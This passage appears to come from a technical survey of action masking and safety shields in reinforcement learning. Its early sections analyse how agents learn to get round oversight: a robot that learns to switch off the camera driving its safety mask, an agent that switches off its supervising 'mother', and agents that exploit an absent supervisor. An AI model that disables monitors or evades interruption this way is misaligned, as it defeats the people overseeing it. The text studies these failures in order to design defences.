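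Switching to Q-learning would not by itself remove the incentive. Its guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which a safety mask prevents. The estimated value of a forbidden action then stays where it started, unless updates to shared network weights change it. If the program takes the maximum over allowed actions only, Q-learning solves the masked problem and acquires the same incentive as PPO. Orseau and Armstrong found that interrupting an agent with certainty can similarly keep it from learning the best policy. Their solution is to interrupt with a probability that rises towards 1 during training, but a safety mask applied this way would let some unsafe actions through.

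### A detour that pays

Suppose a delivery robot has to travel along a corridor of 20 cells. It can move slowly, at one cell per step, or fast, at two. The reward is -1 for each step and 50 for arriving. A camera detects people, and the mask blocks fast movement while the camera is on. A switch in a side passage, two steps from the entrance, turns the camera off. The safety check then finds no people and allows fast movement.

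| Route | Steps | Return without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, slowly | 20 | 30 |
| To the switch and back, then fast | 14 | 36 |
| Straight ahead, fast (forbidden) | 10 | 40 |

The best policy under this mask switches off the camera. If the designer trusted the mask to prevent collisions and left collisions out of the reward, nothing offsets the gain of 6. A collision penalty would make the direct route better only if it averaged more than 6 per fast trip.

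PPO could learn this route one step at a time. While the robot always goes straight, the critic values the entrance at 30 and the cell halfway to the switch at 29. Suppose random exploration then takes the robot to the switch a few times, and the critic learns that with the camera off this cell is worth 38 (50 minus two steps back and ten fast ones). The advantage of stepping onto the switch from the halfway cell is

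$$-1 + 38 - 29 = +8$$

If the switch did not affect the mask, the last cell would be worth 28 and the advantage would be −2. Once the robot presses the switch reliably, the halfway cell is worth 37, and the advantage of entering the side passage rises from −2 to +6. The network doesn't have to represent what the camera or the mask is for for this to happen.

PPO might also never find this route. Until the halfway cell's estimated value rises, each visit to the side passage makes the next one less likely. A longer passage makes the route harder to discover, and a detour of ten or more steps would not increase the return. A policy that leaves the switch alone in training may therefore have no incentive to use it, or may not have found it.

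Penalties have a similar weakness if they depend on a supervisor. In another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Rainbow's indifference to interruptions did not help, because the supervisor changed the reward and not the action.

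### Evidence from later experiments

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO with modified actions to steer a simulated drone through traffic. In training, a supervisor sometimes takes over the steering temporarily. The experiment doesn't test for the state incentive, because the takeovers start at random times and the drone cannot avoid them by flying differently.

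But their training method would not remove that incentive. It drops the policy's advantage on steps where the supervisor steers, but the critic still learns from the whole flight. If takeovers happened only in certain places and reduced the drone's reward, the critic would lower its value estimates for those places, and the policy would learn to turn away before reaching them.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) gives a simulated agent, the child, the option of switching off its supervisor, the mother. In the versions where the mother stopped the child, the child frequently switched her off in all five runs of each version. In the versions where she corrected the child instead, the probability that it switched her off rounded to zero. This fits the corridor arithmetic if the child loses less reward from a correction than from a stop, since it then gains less by switching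 her off.

Agents can also avoid restrictions by giving up on the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander with a supervisor that stops it from descending too quickly near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground instead of landing. The paper proves that, when the entropy bonus is very small, the agent's training method amounts to maximising entropy in a masked environment with no task reward, where the only allowed actions are those compatible with avoiding every stop.

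Entropy alone can therefore draw an agent towards less restricted states, where the maximum entropy is higher. Soft actor-critic counts future entropy as part of the return, so with a mask over discrete actions it would put some value on reaching states with more allowed actions. PPO's usual entropy bonus isn't part of the return that the critic predicts, so it doesn't directly favour those states.

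### Removing the gain

The simplest remedy in the corridor is to mask the step onto the switch. The robot can no longer turn the camera off, so its best route is the slow one, with a return of 30. This works well if the designer can list every action that weakens the mask. If the robot could also block the camera's view with a box, the designer would have to forbid that too, even though the robot might need to move boxes for its job.

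A broader remedy is for the designer to include the camera in the safety rule by declaring "camera off" an unsafe state, like a collision. A mask computed from a model, as in Pranger and Könighofer's software, would then forbid stepping onto the switch. It would also cover any other route to that state that the model includes, even one several steps long.

The rule can instead apply the speed limit whenever the camera is off. The detour then takes 24 steps and returns 26, which is 4 less than going straight. This version also protects people if the camera fails on its own, though the robot has to move slowly until someone repairs it. The rule still fails if the lens is blocked and the safety check classifies the dark image as an empty corridor.

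*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes the reward instead. In its gridworld, some tiles signal the agent to shut down, and buttons disable those tiles. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it rejected shutdown, and receives that amount whether it accepts or rejects, plus a bonus of 8 for accepting. Since the prediction assumes that the agent carries on, disabling a tile should not increase the predicted reward. Applying this to a mask would require an estimate of the reward the agent could get without the mask. For the robot in the corridor, that means estimating the return from moving fast while the camera is on, which the robot can never try under the mask.

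## Where a safety mask comes from, and what its errors cost

The safety check did not limit the corridor robot's speed because it treated a dead camera as an empty corridor. A mask can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with it. Its rule may cover too few future steps, or the model may overestimate how well the car brakes.

### Why a mask has to look ahead

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a car that must stop before a stop sign. At regular intervals, the car chooses to accelerate or brake. Suppose it is moving at 20 m/s and chooses once a second. It can accelerate at 2 m/s², brake at 5 m/s², or hold its speed. A choice is safe only if the car has enough room to carry it out for one second and then brake to a full stop before the sign.

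| Action | Distance in the next second | Speed afterwards | Distance to stop from there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 21 m | 22 m/s | 48.4 m | 69.4 m |
| Hold speed | 20 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 60 m |
| Brake | 17.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 40 m |

When the car is 65 metres from the sign, the mask blocks acceleration. At 50 metres it allows only braking, and at 39 metres it allows no action at all. A mask based on a check only one second ahead would still let the car accelerate when it is 22 metres from the sign. A second later, the car would be one metre away and moving at 22 m/s.

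For any speed $v$ and distance $d$, with acceleration $A$, braking $b$ and interval $\varepsilon$, Fulton and colleagues' condition for accelerating is

$$2bd \ge v^2 + (A+b)(A\varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon v)$$

which here gives $10d \ge 694$, or 69.4 metres.

Krasowski and colleagues state the general requirement. An action passes the check only if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one action that also passes. Safety for the whole episode then follows by induction. The agent starts in a state with an allowed action. Whichever allowed action it takes, the next state is safe and has an allowed action too, so the same reasoning applies there and in every later state. (The last state of an episode only has to be safe itself.)

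For the car, braking always remains available. One second of braking shortens the stopping distance by exactly the distance the car covers, so a car that could stop before the sign still can. The mask can also allow more actions as the car slows. After braking for two seconds from 50 metres, the car is moving at 10 m/s with 20 metres left, just enough to hold its speed for another second and still stop in time.

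The requirement is circular, because whether an action meets it depends on whether later actions do. To avoid this, designers can compute in advance a set of states that the system never has to leave, then check only that an action keeps the system inside it. For the car, this set contains every combination with $v^2 \le 10d$. Alternatively, the program can simulate the action followed by a fixed plan, such as full braking, until the system reaches a permanently safe state.

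### Rules written by hand

The easiest mask to build is a rule that an expert already follows. Stappert and colleagues write such rules for scheduling and stock control in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*. One kind of mask allows only actions close to the one given by a rule of thumb. Another sets a limit, such as producing at most twice the last period's demand. In states where someone has proved which actions are optimal, a mask can forbid all the others.

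These rules take almost no computing, but they account only for the consequences their author foresaw. For example, "Never accelerate within 60 metres of the sign" allows some unsafe actions and forbids some safe ones. It allows an acceleration that needs 69.4 metres when the agent is 65 metres from the sign at 20 m/s, and it forbids one that needs only 10.9 metres when the agent is 59 metres away at 5 m/s.

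Stappert and colleagues also describe two ways to combine masks. One allows an action only if both masks allow it. The other gives the first mask priority and applies the second only where the first forbids nothing. Priority is unsuitable for two safety rules, because a speed rule with priority would switch off a pedestrian rule wherever the speed rule forbade anything. Requiring both masks to allow an action avoids this, but two sensible rules may then leave no allowed action.

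### Masks computed from a model

*Reachability analysis* computes all the states an action could lead to, given bounds on the uncertain quantities, and checks that they are all safe. If braking could be anywhere from 4 to 6 m/s², the check has to use 4. Holding speed then requires 70 metres instead of 60, and accelerating requires 81.5 instead of 69.4.

The model can be much simpler than the real system, provided that it covers everything the system might do that matters for safety. Designers often narrow the safety rule as well, so that the car is not held responsible for a collision that other drivers make unavoidable. The main computational burden comes during operation, because the program must check many actions at every step. Krasowski and colleagues warn that if the program can verify only a few actions in time, the agent can't explore enough to find the best one.

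With *theorem proving*, most of the work happens before training. The designer writes the car's choices and its equations of motion as a small program, and a theorem prover checks a proof that the car never passes the sign, however long the program runs. The condition for accelerating is a single inequality in that program, and the mask only has to evaluate that inequality at each step. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) proves a similar rule by induction, using a *loop invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after every round of decision and movement, and implies safety.

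Verification takes little computer time. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) lists eight proofs about car controllers that took about three minutes in total. An expert probably spends longer writing the model and guiding the prover.

Such a proof also assumes that the program is given the sign's position, although a real car has to find the sign in a camera image. Fulton and colleagues tested one solution on the video game Road Runner. Their program finds the dangerous objects by matching small templates against the screen and bases the mask on their positions, while the policy still learns from the whole image. The guarantee then depends on the template matching, which nobody had proved correct.

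*Model checking* can deal with chance. For the lava and adversary grids, Pranger and Könighofer computed the risk of each action as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s',\, h-1)$$

where $T$ gives the probability of each next state and $h$ is the number of steps the check looks ahead. The last factor is the lowest probability of disaster within the remaining steps that any policy could achieve from $s'$. The mask allows actions whose risk stays below a threshold. The designer has to supply every probability that matters for safety, and a function that matches each observation to a state of the model. The software also lists every state individually, which restricts it to small problems.

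Whether the mask works can depend on $h$. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) varied $h$ in several simulated tasks with a risk threshold of 5 per cent. In the crossroads task, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but can end in an unsafe state. In the gravity task, the agent earns reward at checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later checkpoints are riskier. The table shows the final policies' average reward and share of unsafe episodes over 100 runs.

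| Steps ahead | Crossroads reward | Crossroads unsafe | Gravity reward | Gravity unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In the crossroads task, a mask with a 75-step lookahead was no better than one with a 6-step lookahead. In the gravity task, each increase in lookahead made the agent safer but reduced its reward. The agents used Q-learning instead of PPO, but a mask with too short a lookahead will allow the same actions whichever algorithm it is used with.

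### Masks learned from mistakes

When nobody can write the rules or the model, the program can learn the mask. Feasibility classifiers learn it from simulator labels. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, start with an empty mask table instead. Whenever their PPO agent makes a catastrophic mistake, the program records the state and action, then masks that action in that state from then on. If several agents share the table, each also avoids the mistakes recorded by the others. In a simple test environment, this agent had fewer catastrophes and higher returns than ordinary PPO.

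The table doesn't generalise. A car will almost never be at exactly the same speed and distance twice, so the table would have to record a separate accident for every slightly different approach to the sign. A network trained on the recorded mistakes can generalise, but it may forbid safe actions and may even let the agent repeat a mistake.

It can also be hard to tell which action was the mistake. Shperberg and colleagues describe a chain of states in which both available actions lead one step closer to disaster. A program that blamed the last action before each accident would eventually forbid both actions in the last state, leaving an empty mask, but would still allow the action that led into the chain, which was the real mistake. Their agent avoids this problem because the environment labels the true mistakes. They suggest that developers could get such labels by running a simulator backwards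 or from experts, as in aviation accident investigations.

In Han and colleagues' method, the network only has to learn to read the puzzle board, and the designer supplies the rules. The network's output sets the probabilities in a logic circuit that rules out impossible boards, such as one with two digits in the same cell. The program then applies the rules to the most likely board that remains.

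The circuit can grow exponentially with the number of facts and rules, though the program builds it only once. A 5×5 Sudoku shown as images needed 125 facts and 782 clauses. When an ordinary network replaced the circuit, performance became highly unstable.

This design also makes the mask easier to correct. If the network misreads a digit, the mask will be wrong for several moves at once. When an allowed move turns out badly, the network can learn to read that digit more accurately, which also improves the mask for moves the agent has not tried.

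### Wrongly allowed actions

If a mask allows one unsafe action, the induction argument fails at that step and safety is no longer guaranteed. Suppose the road is wet and the car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5. At 60 metres from the sign, the mask allows the car to hold its speed. A second later, at 40 metres, the mask allows only braking, and the car passes the sign at about 9 m/s even though it has taken only allowed actions.

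Training tends to expose such errors. If arriving sooner earns more reward, PPO will train the car to hold its speed until the last moment the mask allows, where a small error in the model causes an accident. An agent that drove at random would reach that limit far less often.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses monitors that compare each observed change of state with the model's equations. On the wet road, a monitor would report that one second of braking had slowed the car by only 4 m/s. But the car gets this warning only when it brakes, and by then it may be too late to stop.

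Fulton and colleagues argue that a system should keep checking its modelling assumptions while it runs and build a new model when those assumptions fail. In an exploratory experiment, their program learned the effects of its own actions and arrived at far better constraints than its designers had supplied.

Most designers also add a safety margin. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 3 metres, the mask can subtract 3 metres from every reading. This prevents accidents when the sensor overestimates the distance, but it forbids safe actions when the sensor is right.

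### Wrongly forbidden actions

Krasowski and colleagues accept errors of this second kind by design. Their safety check may reject a safe action but must never approve an unsafe one. This preserves the safety guarantee, but the best policy may include an action that the check rejects. If demand suddenly triples, for example, a rule that limits production to twice the previous demand rules out the right amount. Stappert and colleagues found that masks improved learning considerably in some of their problems, but overly restrictive masks could lead to worse results.

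An accident can reveal that a mask wrongly allows an action, but ordinary masked training doesn't reveal when it wrongly forbids one. The agent never takes the forbidden action, so the batch contains no reward for it and the critic isn't trained on its outcome. The learning curve still looks normal as the agent converges to the best policy the mask permits.

Brorholt and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to learn the mask's model during training. Their method assumes the designer knows which states each action can lead to, but not how likely each state is. The program keeps an interval for each unknown probability and narrows it as data arrive. Every 1,000 episodes, it recomputes the mask, assuming the worst case within the intervals. The table compares the final policies in the gravity task, where the masks looked 100 steps ahead.

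| Mask | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned during training | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The learned mask was about as safe as the exact one but earned less than half the reward. A worst-case mask treats an action with little data like one that is known to be dangerous, and blocking the action prevents the agent from collecting more data on it. Updating the mask more often did not solve this. With a new mask every 250 episodes, the reward fell to −2.32 in the gravity task but rose in another.

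An overly cautious mask can reduce safety. In an aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early and collected most of its data there. That made the route look safer than the alternatives, and the mask kept the agent on it even if a safer one existed.

Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the mask when it explores at random, on 5 per cent of steps, so that it can discover such errors. When exploration had to obey the mask, the agent missed better routes in two of the five tasks. This remedy is suitable only where an occasional unsafe step is acceptable, and there is less need for a mask if many such steps are acceptable.

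Sometimes an agent can learn from allowed actions whether a masked action would be safe. In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026), a vehicle has to stop before a wall with brakes of unknown strength. On each run it picks the highest speed that a cautious estimate of the brakes permits, brakes fully, and measures the deceleration. With 40 metres to the wall and an estimate of 4 m/s², it may start at 17.9 m/s. As the measurements converge on 5 m/s², the limit rises to 20 m/s, and the vehicle is very unlikely to have exceeded a safe speed on the way. Every safe run measures the braking strength, which determines whether a faster run would be safe, whereas an agent that the mask keeps off a bridge gets no such evidence about the bridge.

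### When nothing is allowed

With a correct model and full look-ahead, a mask always leaves at least one action available after a safe start. If a mask with full look-ahead becomes empty, then the model is wrong, the system started outside the safe states, or the designer accepted some risk. For instance, a risk threshold of 1 per cent may allow an action that leads one time in a hundred to a state where disaster is certain, so every action there fails the check.

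The program then needs a fallback. For the car at 39 metres, the fallback is full braking, so the car passes the sign at about 3 m/s instead of 20. Shperberg and colleagues switch to a default policy, and Pranger and Könighofer's software allows only the least risky action. Brorholt and colleagues allow every action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest, so the agent keeps some choice.

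Brorholt and colleagues' cautious masks used the fallback most of the time before the first update, when there were no data, and in the aircraft task they continued to do so. The risk threshold does not hold on steps that use the fallback, so a developer should count those steps separately.

### Soft masks

A hard mask needs a yes or no for each action, but a sensor may report only an 80 per cent chance of an obstacle. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use the probability directly. They multiply the network's probability for each action by the chance that the action is safe, then rescale:

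$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\;\pi(a \mid s)}{P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)}, \qquad P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s) = \sum_b P(\text{safe} \mid s,b)\,\pi(b \mid s)$$

In their example, a car's sensors give a probability of 0.8 for an obstacle ahead, 0.2 for one on the left and 0.5 for one on the right. Accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90 per cent of the time, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Suppose also that turning into an obstacle always causes a crash and the other two actions are safe.

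| Action | Network's probability | Chance of being safe | After the soft mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The chance that the car picks a safe action rises from 0.52 to 0.68. According to the same safety model, the reweighting can never lower this chance, because it moves probability towards actions that are safer than average. If each action's chance of being safe is 0 or 1, the formula becomes an ordinary mask.

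Yang and colleagues train with $\log \pi^+$ in the policy gradient. The gradient of $\log \pi^+$ differs from that of $\log \pi$ by the term $-\nabla_\theta \log P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)$, which corresponds to the $\log Z$ term of a hard mask. Omitting this term would be the soft-mask equivalent of naive masking.

The network can still overpower a soft mask. If accelerating pays well, training can raise the network's own probability for it to 0.97, and after the reweighting it is still about 0.92. Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss, with a weight α:

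$$L_{\text{safety}} = -\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s)$$

The loss is zero when the reweighted policy is certain to act safely. The loss uses the safety estimates for all available actions, so the network can learn to avoid an action without trying it.

They tested the method with PPO in three simulated games, in two configurations each, with five seeds and 600,000 steps per run. With noisy sensors, their agents had 51 per cent fewer violations than ordinary PPO agents and 25 per cent fewer than agents with a hard shield, at slightly higher returns. Combining the reweighting and the loss gave fewer violations than either alone. Some of the advantage over the hard shield may come from the gradient, since Yang and colleagues describe such shields as updating the unmasked policy.

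In the car-racing game, the hard shield caused 18 per cent more violations than ordinary PPO, even with perfect sensors. The sensors showed where the grass was but did not account for the car's inertia, so the shield lacked the look-ahead that the stop-sign example requires.

Yang and colleagues also tried looking further ahead in a version of Pac-Man. Going from one step to three lowered the normalised violation score from 0.82 to 0.57 and slightly raised the return. But the time for one safety calculation rose from 0.01 seconds with one step to 0.66 with three and 27 with four.

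### Shielding a whole manoeuvre

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* describes an agent that looks further ahead without that drawback. The agent steers a car through a simulated city by choosing options, each of which drives to the next intersection in one direction. A critic learns the probability that the car will complete the whole option safely. If an option takes ten steps and each is safe with probability 0.99, a one-step check gives a risk of 1 per cent, while the critic should learn a risk of almost 10 per cent.

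The critic needs no model of how the car moves. For option $o$, its estimate $\hat{P}$ moves towards a target after every step:

$$y = P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\left[\beta(s') + (1-\beta(s'))\,\hat{P}(\text{safe} \mid s', o)\right]$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is the probability that the option ends on reaching $s'$. If the option ends there, only the current step's safety counts. Otherwise the program multiplies the current step's safety by the estimate for the rest of the option. The soft-mask formula then reweights options instead of individual actions.

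The experiments used PPO with ten seeds and 500,000 steps per run. On the smaller map, the car repeats its previous move 30 per cent of the time, whatever the agent chooses, to imitate inertia. Option shielding had 98 per cent fewer violations there than a soft mask over single actions when the critic was trained beforehand, and 75 per cent fewer when it learned alongside the policy. The 75 per cent figure is more relevant to a developer who has no earlier data to train the critic on. Nearly all the methods learned an almost optimal route on this map.

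On the larger map, the agent with the single-action mask never learned to reach the goal, so its low number of violations means little. Option shielding with a critic that learned during training solved the task with 87 per cent fewer violations than unshielded PPO over the same options, and 83 per cent fewer than a Lagrangian version. The extra computing time was moderate. Ordinary PPO took 106 seconds per 100,000 steps on the smaller map, the single-action mask took 126, and option shielding took 111 with a pretrained critic or 193 with one that learned during training.

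These tests assumed noise-free sensors, correct safety rules and a ready-made set of options. The critic also assesses safety only up to the end of the current option, so it can rate an option as perfectly safe even if it takes the car to an intersection where every onward route is dangerous.

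## Masking continuous actions

Most of the masks described so far exclude actions from a list. A steering angle or motor thrust can take any value in a range, so there are no individual logits to overwrite. For each control, PPO's network instead outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution, and the program samples the action from it. The normal density is positive everywhere, so every unsafe value remains possible.

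A continuous mask has to reshape the policy's whole distribution over actions. A designer could instead divide each action's range into steps and mask the resulting list, but a robot with six joints and 11 settings per joint has almost 1.8 million combinations, and the best action may fall between two settings.

### Rescaling to a box

If every control has its own safe range, the program can rescale each one separately. With a full range from $l$ to $u$ and a safe range from $l_s$ to $u_s$, the formula of Krasowski and colleagues is

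$$a' = l_s + (a - l)\,\frac{u_s - l_s}{u - l}$$

If a car can steer from −1 to 1 but only 0.2 to 0.6 is safe, a raw action of 0 becomes 0.4 and a raw action of 1 becomes 0.6.

The safe set here is a box, with a separate range for each control. This fails when two controls act together. On a drone with two rotors, the sum of the thrusts lifts the drone and the difference tilts it. If each thrust runs from −1 to 1 and the two may differ by at most 0.1, the safe actions again form a diagonal strip. The largest box inside it covers less than 3 per cent of the strip. Within that box the total thrust can vary by only 0.2, out of a possible 4, so the agent has almost no control over lift. For a quadrotor of this kind, *Excluding the Irrelevant* reports that the program often found no suitable box. The paper proposes three masks for more flexible shapes.

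### The ray mask

The *ray mask* pulls every action towards the centre $c$ of the safe set:

$$a' = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{full}}(a)}\,(a - c)$$

The two λs are the distances from the centre, in the direction of $a$, to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the full range. If the raw thrusts are (0.8, 0.4), the full range ends at (1, 0.5) in that direction and the safe strip ends at (0.2, 0.1), a fifth as far from the centre. The thrusts are therefore scaled to a fifth, and the drone executes (0.16, 0.08). The safe set has to be *convex*, meaning that a straight line between two safe actions never leaves it.

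The ray mask also changes actions that are already safe. In the steering example, it changes a safe raw action of 0.5 to 0.43. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) lists few interventions among the desirable properties of a safeguard, and the ray mask intervenes almost every time. However, it always maps different raw actions to different executed actions, so it avoids the aliasing that occurs with projection.

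The mask doesn't change PPO's gradient. The density of the executed action equals the density of the raw action times a factor that measures how much the mask compresses the space at that point. This factor doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so it disappears from the gradient of the log-probability and cancels in the probability ratio. The program can therefore record the raw action, treat the mask as part of the environment and leave PPO's code unchanged.

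The argument depends on raw actions lying within the full range. Samples from a normal distribution can fall outside that range, and if the program clips them to the nearest edge, some aliasing returns at the edges.

### The generator mask

A *zonotope* is a convex shape built from a centre $c$ and a set of directions called *generators*, which form the columns of a matrix $G$:

$$\{\,c + G\beta \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1\,\}$$

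Each coordinate $\beta_i$ determines how far to go along one generator. For the two rotors, a centre of (0, 0) and the matrix

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.95 & -0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

describe a zonotope that covers 97 per cent of the safe strip. Its first generator changes both thrusts together and its second changes them in opposite directions.

With the *generator mask*, the policy chooses β and the program executes $a' = c + G\beta$. Choosing β = (0.5, −1) gives thrusts of 0.425 and 0.525, which differ by the permitted 0.1. The policy controls lift and tilt instead of the separate thrusts. The number of generators must be the same in every state because the network has a fixed number of outputs.

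If β follows a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the executed action is also normal, and the gradient with respect to the mean becomes

$$\nabla_\mu \log \pi'(a' \mid s) = G^\top (G \Sigma G^\top)^{-1}(a' - c - G\mu)$$

With as many generators as controls and an invertible $G$, the altered gradient reduces to the ordinary one. With more generators, different choices of β can produce the same action. For example, if a steering angle has a centre of 0.4 and generators of 0.3 and 0.1, then β = (1/3, 0) and β = (0, 1) both give an angle of 0.5. For a policy with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1, the ordinary gradient is (0.33, 0) for the first β and (0, 1) for the second, while the altered gradient is (0.3, 0.1) for both. The altered gradient is the average of the ordinary one over all the βs that lead to the same action, so the two have the same mean, but the altered one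 is less noisy.

### The distributional mask

The *distributional mask* is the closest relative of discrete masking. It sets the density to zero outside the safe set and rescales the rest:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{Z(s)} \ \text{ for safe } a, \qquad Z(s) = \int_{\text{safe}} \pi(b \mid s)\, db$$

The gradient of $\log \pi'$ therefore contains the same extra term, $-\nabla_\theta \log Z$, as in the discrete case. *Excluding the Irrelevant* drops this term, as naive masking does for discrete actions, because the gradient of the integral is intractable for zonotopes. The paper acknowledges that this biases the update.

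Omitting the extra term can reverse the direction of an update. The policy from the projection example has speeds with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the safe limit is 0.5. Under the mask, its average executed speed is 0.37. If a speed of 0.4 turns out well, the mean should rise, because 0.4 is faster than that average. The correct gradient with respect to the mean is +0.7. Without the extra term it is −5, because 0.4 is below the unmasked mean of 0.6. As with discrete masks, these errors would cancel on average only if the critic were exact.

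Sampling is also harder than masking logits. The paper uses a random walk inside the safe set. Each step picks a random direction, finds where the line through the current point in that direction leaves the set, and samples a new point on the line from the truncated density. With $N$ controls, the walk takes $N^3$ steps before accepting an action, or 8 steps for two rotors and 216 for six joints.

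### Four tasks with PPO

*Excluding the Irrelevant* compares the masks with plain PPO and with a method that replaces unsafe actions with random safe ones. It uses ten seeds per setting and tunes hyperparameters separately for each method and task. In the "Seeker" task, an agent moves across a plane to a goal while avoiding an obstacle. Two further tasks involve stabilising a quadrotor, with two controls in 2D and four in 3D. In these three tasks, the safe set keeps the agent from colliding or from leaving a region where it can remain safe. On average, this set covers 70 per cent of the full action range for the Seeker, 28 per cent for the 2D quadrotor and 25 per cent for the 3D one.

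The fourth task is the two-legged walker with a limit on the combined power of its six joints. Exceeding the limit ends the episode, though the limit is unrelated to danger in any particular state. The permitted actions fill about 8 per cent of the range.

The table gives the average return after training. The figures in brackets show training time as a multiple of plain PPO's.

| Method | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker |
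|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −71.0 (1) | −0.80 (1) | −1.00 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Random replacement | −60.2 (18) | −0.25 (2.7) | −0.68 (3.6) | 235 (2.5) |
| Ray mask | −20.5 (19) | −0.26 (3.0) | −0.63 (4.1) | 1,942 (2.7) |
| Generator mask | 18.6 (16) | −0.25 (2.4) | −0.68 (3.1) | 1,444 (1.6) |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 (36) | −0.23 (3.9) | −0.66 (6.3) | not run (about 170) |

Every mask beat plain PPO on every task where the paper tested it. The results against replacement were mixed, and on both quadrotors replacement did as well as the masks, within the variation between runs. The more flexible safe sets may have closed the gap that the earlier benchmark found with a box mask.

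On the Seeker, agents trained with action replacement often reached the goal during training but failed in all ten test runs that the paper plots. The paper attributes these failures to testing with the policy's mean action instead of a random sample. Tuning may also have contributed, since the hyperparameter search selected a learning rate for replacement about 400 times smaller than the ray mask's.

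The paper suggests that masking beats replacement when the safe set is not too small a part of the action range. This fits the results for the Seeker and the quadrotors but not the walker, where the permitted set was smallest and yet the ray mask got eight times as much reward as replacement.

Plain PPO's return on the walker was 1 mostly because its episodes ended quickly. When exceeding the limit no longer ended the episode, plain PPO slightly outscored the ray mask but almost always broke the limit. The ray mask kept most of that return while staying within the limit. The generator mask did worse, probably because the policy had to choose 36 coordinates for six joints. In early trials with 12 generators, which describe a smaller permitted set, it did better than the ray mask.

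Most of the extra time goes into computing the safe sets, which action replacement also requires. The slowdown factors on the Seeker are large partly because plain PPO trained in under three minutes, compared with 52 minutes for the ray mask. The distributional mask's slowdown factor of 170 comes from the random walk, which made a full evaluation on the walker impractical.

### Restoring the missing term

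Three of the same authors returned to the distributional mask a year later. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, compute the normalising term exactly when the safe set is a box and the controls are independent:

$$Z = \prod_i \left[F\!\left(\frac{u_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right) - F\!\left(\frac{l_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right]$$

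Here $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the safe limits for control $i$, and $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The formula is differentiable and takes little compute, and the program can sample each control directly without a random walk.

They trained PPO and SAC ten times each on 2D and 3D versions of the Seeker with several obstacles, and on a 2D quadrotor. With box-shaped safe sets, agents that ignored the normalising term struggled or failed on all three tasks. PPO with the exact term earned the highest return of any PPO variant on the quadrotor, even though a box is a poor fit for two coupled rotors. The term is therefore worth including for boxes, especially as it takes little compute.

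This result is worse than for discrete actions, where naive masking still solved most of the harvesting maps. PPO's clipping may explain part of the difference. Suppose the policy's mean speed has drifted to 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the mask limits speed to 0.5. The executed speeds then cluster around 0.46, more than five standard deviations below the mean. Lowering the mean by 0.01 raises the uncut density at 0.46 by about 30 per cent, which exceeds PPO's usual clipping limit of 20 per cent. PPO therefore stops learning from well-rewarded actions almost immediately, even though the density under the mask has hardly changed.

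For convex sets that are not boxes, the evidence is less clear. Stolz and colleagues approximate $Z$ using the largest box that fits inside the safe set, the smallest box that encloses it, or a weighted average of the two. The average was the most accurate on 6,000 random examples. In training, the enclosing box often worked best, although it had the largest errors in three or more dimensions. They attribute its training performance to numerical problems that occur when the estimate of $Z$ is very small, which is less likely with a larger box.

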